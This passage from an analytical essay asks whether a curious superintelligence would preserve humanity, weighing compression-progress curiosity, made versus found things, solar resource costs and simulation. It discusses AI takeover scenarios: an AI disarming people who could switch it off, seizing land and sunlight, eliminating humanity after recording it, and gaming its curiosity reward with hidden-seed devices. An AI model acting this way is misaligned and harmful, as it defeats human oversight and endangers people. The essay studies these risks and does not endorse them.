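Greater intelligence makes the yearly gain fall faster but does not raise its long-run level, which does not depend on *f*. A much better learner, which mastered nine tenths of the remainder each year, would gain 900,000 bits in the first year and about 2,009 in the sixth. It would use up the backlog far sooner and then have to wait for new structure like any other observer.

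Real learning is less smooth than this, because a learner may be stuck for years and then find a rule that explains a great deal at once. Herrmann and Schmidhuber asked how likely another such breakthrough is, given how long ago the last one came. They measure the wait in bits, by how much more complex the learner has allowed its explanations to become since the last breakthrough. Leaving smaller corrections aside, the chance of any further breakthrough roughly halves with each extra bit tried without one. The wait doesn't convert simply into years, because the time needed to try more complex explanations can grow extremely fast.

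If they are right, an AI choosing what to study should prefer whatever has rewarded it most recently, and the size and number of earlier breakthroughs should hardly matter. Even if humanity once fascinated the AI, that would do very little to keep humanity a high priority for study.

How patient the AI should be also depends on what kind of world it thinks it is in. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare a learner that expects data to look like randomly typed strings with one that expects data to come from randomly typed programs. The second assumption seems better for a world with laws. If explanations up to 100 bits more complex could still shorten the description, the second learner considers a further breakthrough about 99 times as likely as the first does and expects about 2,500 times as much progress. However, both learners' expectations fall at the same exponential rate.

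Some objects are exceptions and reveal new structure after a very long wait. They are rare among all possible objects, but an AI need not treat people as if they were picked at random. Herrmann and Schmidhuber allow that an experienced system could judge from an object's content how much new structure it is likely to reveal later. Life and civilisation, which took billions of years to develop, may well be among the exceptions. It is also far from settled whether human history could ever be exhausted as evidence.

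### Whether humanity develops fast enough

Musk's better argument is that a curious AI would want to see how humanity develops. This is the strongest argument he could make under the model, because only new structure keeps the yearly gain from falling to zero. Schmidhuber's remark that AIs lose interest in civilisation once they understand it fits a civilisation that has stopped developing, but ours is still developing.

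A small experiment by Hou and colleagues shows the same effect. They ran a curiosity-driven agent in Montezuma's Revenge, a game where points are very hard to find. The agent's curiosity reward faded as it ran out of new places to explore. After about 20 million steps, it reached a part of the game it had never seen, and the reward rose sharply again. If people keep doing new things, an AI watching them might regain interest in the same way.

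However, *g* measures new structure, which is much scarcer than new events. Every year brings millions of births, songs and quarrels. An AI would need bits to record them, but most would fit patterns it already knew. In Schmidhuber's example, an observer who has learned what faces have in common needs to record only how each new face differs, and this teaches the observer nothing about faces in general. Anything that neither fits a known pattern nor begins a new one is noise to this kind of learner.

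Some developments clearly do start new patterns. Schmidhuber asks on the podcast who could have predicted, 200 years ago, that people would make a living as YouTube bloggers. But he then explains that people do not want to be idle, so they keep inventing jobs, and most of the new ones involve dealing with other people in new ways and winning new kinds of recognition. If one computer scientist can explain two centuries of surprising jobs with such a short rule, a superintelligence could presumably do much better, and the next new job would surprise it less. As it understood more about how humanity develops, it would learn less from each new development.

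Humanity has probably changed most in science and technology over the last few centuries, but these would be among the first areas to stop interesting a superintelligence, because it would usually have already worked out whatever people discovered. Art, politics, religion and private life might stay interesting for longer, because what people do there depends on what they are like and what has happened to them. People living alongside a superintelligence would also be in unprecedented circumstances, and at first even the AI could find their behaviour hard to predict.

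Still, humanity develops at its own pace, however fast its observer thinks. Other AIs could change much faster, so an AI's interest in watching them would settle at a higher level. This supports Schmidhuber's forecast better than the comparison with frogs does. It also means that humanity's continued development is not enough for Musk's argument. Humanity must also either yield new structure faster than the other things the AI could watch, or take so few resources to watch that even a small yearly gain is worth having. The second is more plausible, since an AI with the resources of a solar system might spare a few instruments for a planet where it could learn something new every decade or so.

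## Why things made on purpose could be more interesting than things found

Even if a planet takes few resources to watch, other things compete with it for a superintelligence's attention, and the superintelligence could make most of them itself. Premises 2 to 4 of the creation argument are that found things were not shaped to interest the AI, that the AI can shape things to interest itself, and that its best creations will therefore interest it more than the best things it finds. Much of the case for this depends on counting.

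### The search argument

Imagine a list that ranks *N* found things and *M* possible designs by how interesting the AI would find each of them. Suppose the two groups are alike in how interest varies within them, so that knowing which group an item belongs to tells the AI nothing about its rank. Every item is then equally likely to come first, and the chance that a found thing does so is

$$P = \frac{N}{N+M}$$

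Suppose there are a million found things and a billion designs, and each is equally likely to be the most interesting. The chance that the most interesting one is a found thing is then about one in a thousand, however common or rare exceptional items are.

*M* counts only the designs that the AI can examine, but the AI is unlikely to run out of them. A strand of DNA 200 letters long has about 10<sup>120</sup> possible sequences, while the observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Life on Earth can therefore have produced only a tiny fraction of those sequences.

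The formula gives the chance of coming first but not the margin. We can estimate the margin by assuming that interest follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. A standard deviation is roughly how far a typical item lies from the mean. The best of 1,000 items would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, the best of a million about 4.9, and the best of a billion about 6.1. Each thousandfold increase in the number of items searched adds less than the one before.

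Some quantities, such as personal wealth, have far more extreme cases than a bell curve would predict. If interest followed a similar pattern, with half as many items reaching a given level as reached half that level, the most interesting of a million items would typically be about a thousand times as interesting as the most interesting of 1,000. Nobody knows which pattern interest would follow for a superintelligence, so the search argument is much stronger evidence that a made thing would be the most interesting than of how much more interesting it would be.

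### What evolution and culture have already selected

The formula also assumes that found things are no better than designs drawn at random, which greatly underrates them. Nearly every random strand of DNA does nothing, and nearly every random string of letters is gibberish. Organisms come from billions of years of selection for survival and reproduction, and the stories we still have are ones that people thought worth retelling. Premise 2 can still be true, since nobody shaped these things to interest an AI, but things with the qualities that were selected also tend to be interesting. For example, an animal needs a highly structured body and nervous system to survive in a changing world, and a curious learner looks for structure.

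An invented case shows how much this could matter. Suppose selection has pushed 1,000 found things to 10 standard deviations above the average random design in some quality, such as fitness for survival. Suppose also that this quality has a correlation of 0.3 with interest, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The found things are then 3 standard deviations more interesting than random designs on average. They still differ from one another, with a spread of 0.95, so the best of them stands at about

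$$0.3 \times 10 + 0.95 \times 3.24 \approx 6.1$$

Random design matches that only after about a billion tries. The result is very sensitive to the correlation:

| Correlation between the selected quality and interest | Best of 1,000 found things, in standard deviations | Random designs needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 4.2 | about 50,000 |
| 0.3 | 6.1 | about a billion |
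| 0.5 | 7.8 | about 200 trillion |

There are also far more than 1,000 found things. With a billion of them and a correlation of 0.3, the best would be near 8.8, and random design would need about a billion billion tries to match it.

The correlation might also be close to zero, or even negative. Selection for survival often favours reliability, which makes things predictable. For example, a healthy heart beats steadily, and a warm-blooded animal keeps its temperature almost constant. The correlation also depends on the AI's standard. It could be high for things human culture has selected if the AI learned what is interesting from human writing, but it would be low if the AI cared about something that no ancestor or reader ever cared about. Still, this objection defeats the simple count, because an AI that only shuffled atoms and looked at the results might well spend ages without making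 anything as interesting as a rainforest.

### A designer does not search at random

The breeders who produced modern wheat did not sow random DNA. They bred from the best plants they had.

Suppose an AI starts with a design of average interest and makes 100 variants of it, whose interest varies around the original's with a spread of half a standard deviation. The best variant will be about 1.25 standard deviations above the original. If the AI then makes 100 variants of that one, and continues for five rounds in total, it reaches about 6.3 standard deviations above average after examining 500 designs. Random search needs about a billion designs to reach 6.1.

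This is too generous to the designer, because it assumes that a change is always as likely to help as to hurt. Most changes to an already good design make it worse, so progress slows. Evolution also keeps the better variants, and it has done so across a whole planet for some four billion years. But it selected for reproduction, and so favored interesting things only to the extent that interest was correlated with reproduction. An AI would select for interest itself. It could also reject most bad designs without building them, and it could start from what evolution has already achieved. If it started with the best found thing, at 6.1, one round would raise that to about 7.3 under the same generous assumptions.

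So the objection doesn't refute premise 4, but the AI may owe much of its success to things it found. It would have good reason to study life on Earth while it was still learning how to make something better.

A designer must also judge what will interest it before it has studied the result. Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out that the usual measures of interest show how much a system has learned only after it has done the learning. They consider generating things that are both new to the system and learnable an open problem, especially since what is new and learnable changes as the system learns. Present systems therefore fall short of what premise 3 requires. A superintelligence would presumably do better, but the definition of superintelligence does not guarantee that it would do this perfectly.

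A maker can learn a lot from its own creation even though it knows what it put in, because knowing how to make a thing is different from knowing what it will do. The rules of Go fit on a page, yet people have been discovering new ways to play it for more than two thousand years. An AI that wanted surprises could make things whose behaviour it couldn't predict, and by some standards of what is interesting, this would be very easy.

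### Devices with a hidden seed

Schmidhuber's *Driven by Compression Progress* defines curiosity as the desire to "create or discover" data with regularities that the learner does not yet know. By this measure, therefore, learning from something it made counts as much as learning from something it found. Schmidhuber presented the theory at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI (The New Atlantis, 2009).

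Yudkowsky raised an objection in the questions after the talk, and he and Soares explain it in *Taking the AI's Perspective*, another part of their book's online supplement. They argue that an AI that wanted only to find simple explanations for its observations could build devices that produce complicated data from a simple hidden "seed" and then reveal the seed.

The trick relies on a pseudorandom generator, a short program that turns a small secret number, called a seed, into a long stretch of data. The data look random to anyone who doesn't know the seed. Suppose a device picks a 256-bit seed, hides it from the AI, and outputs a million bits. The AI finds no pattern, so it needs a million bits to record them. Then the device reveals the seed. The AI already has the generator, so it can replace the whole record with the 256-bit seed and regenerate the data from that. It has made 999,744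 bits of compression progress, compared with 300 for the half-understood machine in the earlier example. The device then picks a new seed and repeats the process.

A screen of static scores nothing on this measure, but the device's output does score, because it looks like static until the device supplies a short description of it. The AI loses no points for first taking in a million puzzling bits, because the formula compares two descriptions of the same data and ignores the effort of receiving it. At the end of the cycle, the AI has learned only a number that the device chose.

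Yudkowsky and Soares admit that people would find this hollow. But an AI with this goal would have no reason to avoid what seems hollow to us. They estimate that it could satisfy itself thousands or millions of times more per second this way than by keeping people around to talk to. They think Schmidhuber saw that an AI could get some of what it wanted from human science and art, but did not ask how it could get the most.

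Moshe Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, credits Steve Rayhawk with a similar thought experiment and works out when it fails. If the AI measures only the length of a description and ignores its running time, it can record the first few bits of the data and add a short program that tries every possible seed until one reproduces them. That description is already almost as short as the seed, so being told the seed saves almost nothing. In Looks's version, where the data are exponentially longer than the seed, the saving is still very small if running time is given a little weight.

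However, Looks grants that compression progress is meant for agents with limited computing power, which cannot try every seed. A superintelligence would also be limited, because it could never test all of the roughly 10<sup>77</sup> possible values of a 256-bit seed. The devices would therefore work on it as well as on anyone.

His remedy is to weight data by importance in advance, so that progress on books or human faces counts but progress on such sequences does not. He believes that human interest is weighted like this, and that even music and mathematics interest us because they grow out of bodily experience. Such weights would stop an AI from building the devices, but they would not favour found things over made ones. A face the AI designed to be worth studying would count as much as a real person's. To favour found things, the weights would have to depend on where a thing came from,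 which is a different kind of standard.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber distinguish between an object that merely has patterns of its own and one that lets the learner describe what it already knew more briefly, and they consider the second more interesting. This suggests another possible remedy. A builder could exclude the output of a seed device, which is of the first kind, by rewarding only progress on older knowledge. Many made things would still qualify, including experiments, which people design to learn about other things. But experiments often reveal facts about the found world, so this reward would at least keep the AI interested in such facts.

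The devices are counterexamples to one formula, which may not be a good account of interest anyway. The New Atlantis's reporter objected that people enjoy the intricate surface of a Jackson Pollock painting, not whatever simple equations might lie behind it. An AI with richer tastes could find the devices as dull as we do. Yudkowsky and Soares draw the more general lesson that we can predict what an agent will do by asking how it could get more of whatever it wants. If a person can think of a better way to get it than keeping humans, a superintelligence can find one at least as good.

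They support this with an experiment on beetles. Some biologists had once hoped that animals would evolve to restrain their appetites for the good of the group. In the late 1970s Michael J. Wade and his colleagues created conditions that favoured groups of beetles whose numbers grew slowly. The numbers did stay down, but no beetles ate less. Some became worse at laying eggs, some took longer to mature, and some became cannibals that ate larvae. The experiment is weak evidence of what a superintelligence would do, because a superintelligence, unlike beetles under selection, would understand what people had hoped for. It is better evidence that people predict solutions badly when they imagine only the ones they would like.

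### A standard that favours people

In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares address the hope that an AI would keep people around because they make art. Their example, which they consider more neutral than art, is a superintelligence that loves symmetry. It might value humans because our left and right sides match and we make a great many wheels, but the atoms in a human body could form something much more symmetrical, and the materials of human civilisation could form factories that make symmetrical objects far faster than we do.

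Symmetry is an easy example for the argument, because a perfect crystal is more symmetrical than any animal and takes little skill to grow, whereas nobody knows how to grow anything more interesting than a human being. The argument's next step is harder to answer. Even if the AI had such a peculiar notion of symmetry that humans ranked near the top, the people alive today would not be the most symmetrical humans possible. The AI could clone the most symmetrical person it found, or engineer people who were more symmetrical still, so its standard could favour humans in general without protecting any existing human.

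The same thing happens in the invented case above, where the best found thing scored 6.1 and an edited version of it scored 7.3. If the found thing is a human society, the edited version might be a society with stranger customs or more dramatic quarrels. Patel's phrase "the thing it could turn us into" fits such a society better than a robot.

In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a superintelligence might build other minds to study or talk to, and that under almost any set of values, the most fascinating minds would not be human. "Almost any" depends on the number of possible values, but developers do not pick an AI's values at random from among them. Training on human writing could bring an AI's tastes closer to ours, which makes humans, or something like them, more likely to rank high, but it does little to make existing humans rank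 first.

### When knowledge is only a means

The AI discussed so far wants to know about things for their own sake. An AI interested in things only as means to its goals would also care less about found things once it could make better ones, and for this AI the effect is easy to calculate.

Suppose an AI needs a catalyst for some process, and the one it has is worth 50 to it. A plant that nobody has studied might contain a better one, worth 100, with probability 0.4. Otherwise the plant is worthless for this purpose. If the AI has to choose without studying the plant, it keeps the catalyst it has, because the gamble is worth only 40 on average. If it studies the plant first, it gets 100 in the lucky case and falls back on 50 in the other:

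$$0.4 \times 100 + 0.6 \times 50 = 70$$

Studying the plant is therefore worth 20. Now suppose the AI can design a catalyst that is certain to be worth 90. Without studying the plant it gets 90, and with study it gets

$$0.4 \times 100 + 0.6 \times 90 = 94$$

The same knowledge about the same plant is now worth 4. It has lost four fifths of its value because the AI has a better fallback. If the designed catalyst were worth 100, the knowledge would be worth nothing.

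This comparison assumes that the AI is certain it can design the catalyst. If it learned chemistry from plants, that ability came from studying found things, and more study might improve its designs further. If the AI could learn from a good catalyst in the plant how to make one worth 120, the knowledge would be worth 0.4 × (120 − 90), or 12, which is three times as much as when the AI could only use what it found.

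The value of the knowledge also grows with every use the AI makes of it, while the work of studying the plant stays the same. An AI that ran this process in one factory might not study the plant for a gain of 4. If it ran the process in a million factories, the same research would gain it 4 million. A very large AI could therefore have reason to study things even if each use of the knowledge gained it little. But it would also run out of useful questions about people sooner.

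### Musk's reply to Patel

When Patel asked why an AI would not find robots more interesting than people, Musk said, according to Patel's transcript, that eliminating humanity would free enough resources for only a very small number of extra robots or solar cells. He said the AI would lose the information associated with humanity and never see how humanity might evolve. He also said that scope, the variety of minds, matters as well as scale, and that many copies of one robot would not provide that variety.

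Zvi responded that if the AI cares about variety, it could make its robots different from each other. He also doubted that leaving humans alone to see what happens would be the best way to get interesting things out of all the matter and energy an AI could reach. If the robots need not be identical, Musk's preference for scope counts against his own argument, because an AI that can make new types of mind can add far more scope than one species provides.

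But Musk's remark about the small number of extra robots still holds. If the AI had already made Patel's million varieties, the resources that humanity uses would be enough to make a few more. An AI that built its best ideas first would find each new variety a little less interesting than the last. Humanity would therefore be worth keeping if it were more interesting than the next robot, even if it were less interesting than the best one.

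The more designs the AI has to choose from, the more slowly they get worse as it works down from the best. In the same invented case, humanity is the best found thing, at 6.1 standard deviations. If the AI has examined a billion designs, the best is about as interesting as humanity, but the millionth best is at only 3.1, so humanity is much more interesting than the next robot. If it has examined a billion billion designs, even the millionth best is at 7.0, and humanity is less interesting than every robot the AI has built. Musk's reply therefore works only against an AI with few good designs.

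Drawing on his point about lost information, Musk might answer that a human society and a robot are not interchangeable, so losing the only example of humanity would matter more than its score indicates. The AI could record a great deal about people before eliminating them, but not what they would have done next.

### Being the most interesting thing and being worth the cost

Patel also observed that people who are trying to understand the universe are not expanding the territory of chimpanzees. Musk replied that people could have exterminated chimpanzees but have set up protected zones for them. For this to happen, some people have to care more about protecting chimpanzees than about other uses of the land, even if chimpanzees are not the most interesting thing we know of.

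An AI that wanted as much energy as possible might surround the Sun with collectors, forming a Dyson shell. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, calculates that Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> of the Sun's output, or roughly one part in two billion. If the AI left a gap in the shell for Earth, it would lose that share of the energy. People would need much less than this to stay alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, around one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing their food would take many times more, since plants store only a small part of the light they receive.

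Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky compares asking a superintelligence to spare that much to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion when Yudkowsky wrote, for $77. Arnault can afford $77, but he can't buy everything that costs $77, so he will hand over the money only if he wants what it buys.

Musk hopes that a superintelligent AI would find humanity interesting, which would give it something to want from us. Yudkowsky's remarks about trade explain why that may not be enough. Arnault would pay $77 for a cookie only if he would enjoy it more than he would miss the money and couldn't get an equally good one for less elsewhere. Likewise, humanity would have to be more interesting to the AI than anything else the AI could do with the sunlight humanity uses.

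Suppose the AI gets 2,000 bits of compression progress a year from humanity, the rate at which new structure appeared in the earlier model. If progress on made things is proportional to the energy the AI uses on them, it would gain more by using Earth's sunlight for made things once the Sun's whole output would yield more than about 4.4 trillion bits a year. An AI content with hidden-seed devices would pass that mark almost at once, since a single present-day processor producing a billion pseudorandom bits a second would reach it in about an hour and a quarter.

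Now suppose that made things give diminishing returns, so that the AI must double its energy to gain each further million bits a year. If it left Earth its share of sunlight, it would then lose less than a thousandth of a bit a year, far less than it would gain from humanity. The choice depends on whether the AI runs short of energy before it runs short of good ideas. If it does, it has a better use for even that minute share of sunlight, but otherwise a modestly interesting planet is worth leaving a gap in the shell for.

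The AI may also have uses for energy other than making interesting things. Yudkowsky expects an AI's goals to have many parts, and thinks more energy could probably always serve at least one of them a little better. An AI that had run out of interesting things to make would then still have a use for Earth's sunlight, and its interest in humanity would have to outweigh that use as well.

### Nearby matter

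The figure for sunlight applies to an AI that already controls the Sun's output, but an AI would start on Earth. Its chips, power stations and factories would be here, along with most refined metal. In its early years, matter on Earth would be far more convenient to use than matter elsewhere.

In the long run, Earth has little matter or energy to offer a superintelligent AI. The Sun is about 333,000 times as massive, and *On Eating the Sun* notes that it contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. The essay calls the Sun the most "nutritious" thing reasonably close, because a computer's theoretical maximum speed depends on its energy, most of which is in its mass. Taking Earth apart against its own gravity would also take as much energy as the Sun puts out in about a week. An AI with that much power could more easily get material from the Moon, Mercury or the asteroids.

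Musk expects AI to expand into space well before then. According to Fortune, he argued that solar panels are five times as effective in orbit as on the ground, and that space is the only place where AI can really scale. He told Patel that factories on the Moon could make satellites from lunar soil, which is about 20% silicon, though the first rockets and chips would come from Earth. If AI's growth moves off the planet early, Earth becomes a small site that a large industry has mostly outgrown. But Zvi flatly disbelieved Musk's February 2026 prediction that space would be the cheapest place for AI within three years.

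People live on the planet's surface, which is also the easiest part to use. If an AI's industry doubled every year, starting a year late would leave it with half as much at every later date until it ran out of room to grow. An AI in a hurry might therefore take land, power and materials from people to get established sooner, even though it would hardly miss them a century later. During those early years, it would give up more than the one part in two billion by leaving Earth alone.

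The AI could make up for the delay by growing for longer, but it could not easily undo the loss of humanity. If it was still unsure how interesting people would turn out to be, it would have a reason to wait, because destroying them would end its chance to find out. That reason is only as strong as the AI's belief that it could learn something from people that it could not learn from its own creations.

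## What can be learned only from things the AI did not make

If an AI could answer all of its questions by building things, it would have no reason to wait and see what people turn out to be like. The last step of the creation argument, that understanding things it did not make becomes relatively unimportant, therefore depends on how much an AI can learn by making things. It would still have to study the existing world to learn about the laws and materials that every maker works with, existing dangers, and events it had no part in.

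### Laws and dangers

An AI can choose the recipe for an alloy, but not the temperature at which the alloy melts. It has to measure that, or work it out from laws that someone discovered by measuring other things. So even a very capable AI will always depend on a world it did not make. But this gives it little reason to study any particular thing it did not make, because the same laws hold everywhere. It can measure the charge of an electron as well in its own laboratory as in a rainforest. The exceptions are places with conditions it cannot reproduce, such as the inside of a neutron star. Human bodies consist of ordinary atoms at ordinary temperatures, so an AI could learn the laws of physics without studying them.

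A maker also needs to know what might destroy its work. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, report that in many models, asteroid impacts large enough to threaten civilisation happen at most once every 500,000 years. At one impact per 500,000 years, the chance of one in any century is about 0.02%, which people mostly ignore, but the chance over a million years is about 86%. An AI that expected to last that long would have good reason to track asteroids, and it could learn where they are only by observing the existing world.

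But the AI would study asteroids in order to deflect them or take them apart, and once it had done that to one, it could stop worrying about it. Similarly, people might at first be able to switch the AI off or build a rival to it, so it would have a strong reason to understand them and also to disarm them. Once they posed no threat, it would lose this reason to study them.

### Why evidence of the past has to come from the past

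Suppose an AI wants to know whether a drought struck a certain valley in a certain year, long before anyone kept records, and thinks the chance is 50%. It finds a very old tree there, of a species that grows a narrow ring in 80% of drought years and 20% of other years. The ring for that year is narrow. The AI should now put the probability of a drought at

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

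Now suppose there is no old tree, so the AI simulates one. It has to decide how much rain falls on the simulated valley. Its only guide is what it already believes, so it simulates a drought in half of its runs. The simulated ring comes out narrow in half of them, and it would have done so whether or not the real valley had a drought. The calculation becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = 0.5$$

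and the AI is back where it started.

The real ring is evidence because the real weather helped to shape it. The simulated ring depends on that weather only through what the AI already knew. Information theorists would write this as

$$I(H; M \mid E) = 0$$

where *H* is what happened, *E* is the evidence the AI already has, and *M* is the thing it makes. Once the AI has fully taken *E* into account, *M* contains no further information about *H*. This holds however intelligent the AI is and however well it builds. A made thing can help only if something from outside gets into it. For example, an animal cloned from frozen tissue could reveal a lot about its ancestors, because the AI copied its genes and did not choose them. A telescope is a made thing too, but the light that enters it isn't.

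Cultures hold this sort of evidence too, just as trees and fossils do. The closest relatives of Malagasy, the main language of Madagascar, are spoken in Borneo, on the far side of the Indian Ocean. Linguists can infer from this that people once crossed the ocean, though no written account of the voyage survives. An AI could not learn who settled Madagascar by inventing languages of its own, however many it made or however elegant they were.

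Making things can still help an AI interpret the evidence it finds. In the drought example, the AI had to know how often dry years produce narrow rings, which it could have learned by growing trees under different conditions. Archaeologists do something similar when they chip flint to learn which blows leave which scars, then look for the same scars on ancient tools. So the ability to make things can raise the value of studying found things, because an AI that has grown trees can learn more from an old one. This is an exception to premise 5, which suggests that the ability to make things lowers that value.

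This matters only to an AI that cares what happened. An AI that wants only titanium cubes would have no interest in an ancient drought for its own sake, and would need a practical reason to study human history.

### Human history as a guide to aliens

In 2012, while preparing the survey he later published with Yampolskiy, Kaj Sotala asked readers of LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality, for arguments that an AI would lose something irreplaceable by destroying humanity. He had only two examples so far, one of them Samuel Butler's 1863 claim that machines would need people to help them reproduce. In the thread, *Wanted the AIs will need humans arguments*, one commenter proposed that a broad range of superintelligences would want to study human history to predict aliens.

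An AI spreading through space might one day meet another civilisation, which could be the biggest threat it ever faces. Until then, its best clue to how intelligent life arises and behaves is the one case it knows about. According to this argument, it should therefore preserve the record of that case, study it intensely and run simulations of it. The proposer thought this would hold even for an AI that wanted only to maximise the number of gold atoms, though not for every superintelligence. The argument relies on what Bostrom (2012) calls the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones.

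People already reason about aliens in this way. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Robin Hanson*, Hanson, an economist, notes that humans turn forests into farmland and harbours into cities. He expects that competitive aliens would likewise change whatever they took over. The inference is reasonable, but an AI could draw it from a single page containing a few very general facts about human history.

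The proposer's critics had roughly this in mind. One agreed that an AI would have this motive, but thought it would use only a tiny share of an interstellar civilisation's resources, because further modelling of aliens would produce fewer and fewer insights, and fewer still that the AI could act on. Another thought that a single human generation would provide more than enough data, whereas the proposer's estimate was closer to billions of years.

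A simple model supports the critics. Suppose the AI wants to know how aggressive civilisations are on average. It studies *n* societies from each of *k* civilisations. If *B* is the variance between civilisations and *W* is the variance between societies within one civilisation, the expected squared error of its estimate is

$$\frac{1}{k}\left(B + \frac{W}{n}\right)$$

With invented values of 100 for *B* and 900 for *W*, the results are as follows.

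| Civilisations studied | Societies studied in each | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 10 | 190 |
| 1 | 100 | 109 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 100.9 |
| 2 | 10 | 95 |

In this model, the AI learns more from ten societies in each of two civilisations than from a thousand societies in one. However long it studies humanity, its error never falls below 100, because humanity is only one civilisation. Deeper study would help more if the AI wanted to understand causes, such as how farming leads to states, and not just averages. But billions of years still looks far too long under this model. The model also fits the proposer's concession that human history would matter less once the AI had met advanced aliens.

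Until then, one case is much better than none, and an AI would be foolish to throw the record away. Another critic pointed out that this is not enough to save anyone, because even if there were always more to learn about humanity, keeping people would have to be a better use of resources than anything else the AI could think of. They suggested several subjects that might be better.

If AIs usually replace the species that build them, most of the aliens that the AI meets will be AIs too. It could then learn more from other AIs than from people, since AIs would exist anyway and could be far more diverse. This is a strong point, but the builders still matter, because what an alien AI wants may depend on who built it and what went wrong, and humanity is the AI's only example of a builder.

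The critic also suggested creating tailored life forms, which would let the AI test its theories by experiment, whereas it can only read about human history. But the drought example shows a limit to this. An AI can make a creature to fit any theory and learn a great deal about how it behaves, but this won't show how often such creatures evolve when nobody is trying to make them.

Animals are better for that purpose. Our last common ancestor with octopuses, for example, was probably a simple worm that lived more than 500 million years ago, so their intelligence evolved almost independently of ours. On some questions, they are as close to a second case as anything on Earth. The proposer agreed that an AI would probably preserve part of the ecosystem, but thought that leaving people out would omit some of the most interesting parts of the AI's own origins.

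The last suggestion was to simulate or raise some humans and experiment on them. This would take fewer resources than preserving all of humanity, and it would let the AI try many scenarios, where history offers only one. The proposer was mostly untroubled by the idea of creating living humans for experiments. But if such experiments were enough, the AI could learn to predict aliens without sparing anyone now alive.

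The proposer was not overwhelmingly confident in the argument, and fell back on the point that history cannot be replaced once lost. That is true, but the proposer also expected the AI to back up that history before any early war could destroy it. The AI would then still have the history even if the people were gone.

### What simulations can supply

One commenter in the thread thought that a powerful AI would have to simulate its own history as part of thinking, down to the level of individual human minds. The commenter argued that running many detailed simulations is the best way to predict anything, given enough computing power. Simulations would also let an AI answer some questions that we can't answer from records, such as whether Britain would have industrialised without coal. With a good enough simulation, the AI could remove the coal and see what happened.

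To recover what actually happened, a simulation needs an accurate starting point, because small errors there can grow quickly. If the error in a weather simulation doubles every two days, it is about 33,000 times as large after 30 days. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately would delay an error of that size by only about 20 days. This is why weather forecasters keep feeding new observations into their models. Human history is probably just as sensitive, since a delayed train can change who meets whom and which children they have. Without records, the AI could simulate a thousand plausible histories but could not tell which of them was ours.

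To predict what aliens are like, an AI would want to know how civilisations tend to develop, and for that it would rather have a thousand plausible histories than one real one. Simulation is therefore a better substitute for human history when the AI is studying other civilisations than when it is studying human history itself.

However, the histories are plausible only if the simulated people behave like real ones. If the AI has misunderstood how people respond to fear, every run will contain the same mistake, so a thousand runs can agree and all be wrong. The AI would have to compare the runs with real people to find the mistake, because more computing power would not reveal it.

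Experts disagree about how far thinking can replace this kind of checking. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the physicist David Deutsch, who argues that human minds are universal reasoners and that computers can at best speed up the experiments needed to test theories. They also cite Loosemore's suggestion that a shortage of capable researchers holds back research companies today more than the difficulty of running experiments does. Each view can be right about different problems. The physicists Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had failed to detect any effect of Earth's motion on the speed of light 18 years before Einstein published special relativity, so a better thinker might have reached the theory sooner without new data. But a working model of a complicated machine has to leave things out, and engineers often discover which omissions mattered only when they build the machine. People are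 more like the machine in this respect, because a model of a person also has to leave things out.

Even so, the AI might not need to check its simulated people for very long. If it makes 3,000 predictions about a random sample of people and gets every one right, it can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below one in a thousand. With eight billion people to sample, it could do this in an afternoon. The result would hold only for the circumstances it had tested, so it would have to test again whenever people's lives changed a great deal, which would surely happen if a superintelligence existed.

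The AI could never be sure that its simulation had missed nothing. If leaving people alone means giving up only one part in two billion of the Sun's output, even a very small doubt might be reason enough to keep the originals. This reasoning works best for an AI that is already secure. An AI that people could still stop might gain more from getting rid of them than from keeping them in case the simulation had missed something.

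### Designed proteins and viruses

Biology is a good test of whether being able to design things makes it unnecessary to study existing ones, because AI models have already designed working proteins and whole viruses. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025), Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues used AI to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Their Evo models predict DNA letter by letter, much as a chatbot predicts text.

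King and colleagues chose ΦX174 as a template, a virus of about 5,400 letters and 11 genes that infects the bacterium *E. coli*. The Evo models had already been trained on a very large collection of natural DNA, and the researchers trained them further on about 15,000 genomes from the same family of viruses. They then generated thousands of new genomes, filtered out the unpromising ones and tested about 300 in the laboratory. Sixteen produced working viruses. Some outcompeted ΦX174 in *E. coli*, and a mixture of the sixteen quickly overcame bacteria that had become resistant to ΦX174.

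This gives premise 4 some support, since some of the made viruses did better than the found one by the researchers' chosen standard. But the models depended heavily on found things. They varied a design that evolution had supplied, and one of the more unusual new genomes still matched its nearest known relative at about 93% of positions. Roughly 19 out of 20 designs that reached the laboratory failed, and King and colleagues could tell which ones only by testing them on real bacteria.

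*Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Thomas Hayes and colleagues, 2025) describes ESM3, a model trained on 2.78 billion natural proteins. The researchers gave it a few key features of a natural protein that glows green and had it design the rest. One of the first designs glowed very faintly. Starting from that one, the model produced a protein about as bright as natural ones, although it shared only 58% of its sequence with the closest known fluorescent protein. The researchers estimate that evolution would have needed more than 500 million years to produce that much difference. Yet the design still depended on natural proteins, both to teach the model what makes a protein work and to supply the features in the prompt.

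At least one model has been tested on a kind of natural DNA that was left out of its training. The developers of Evo 2, one of the models that King and colleagues used, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, so that nobody could easily use it to design dangerous ones. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2025) reports that the model performed poorly on the DNA of those viruses, even though it had trained on trillions of letters of other DNA.

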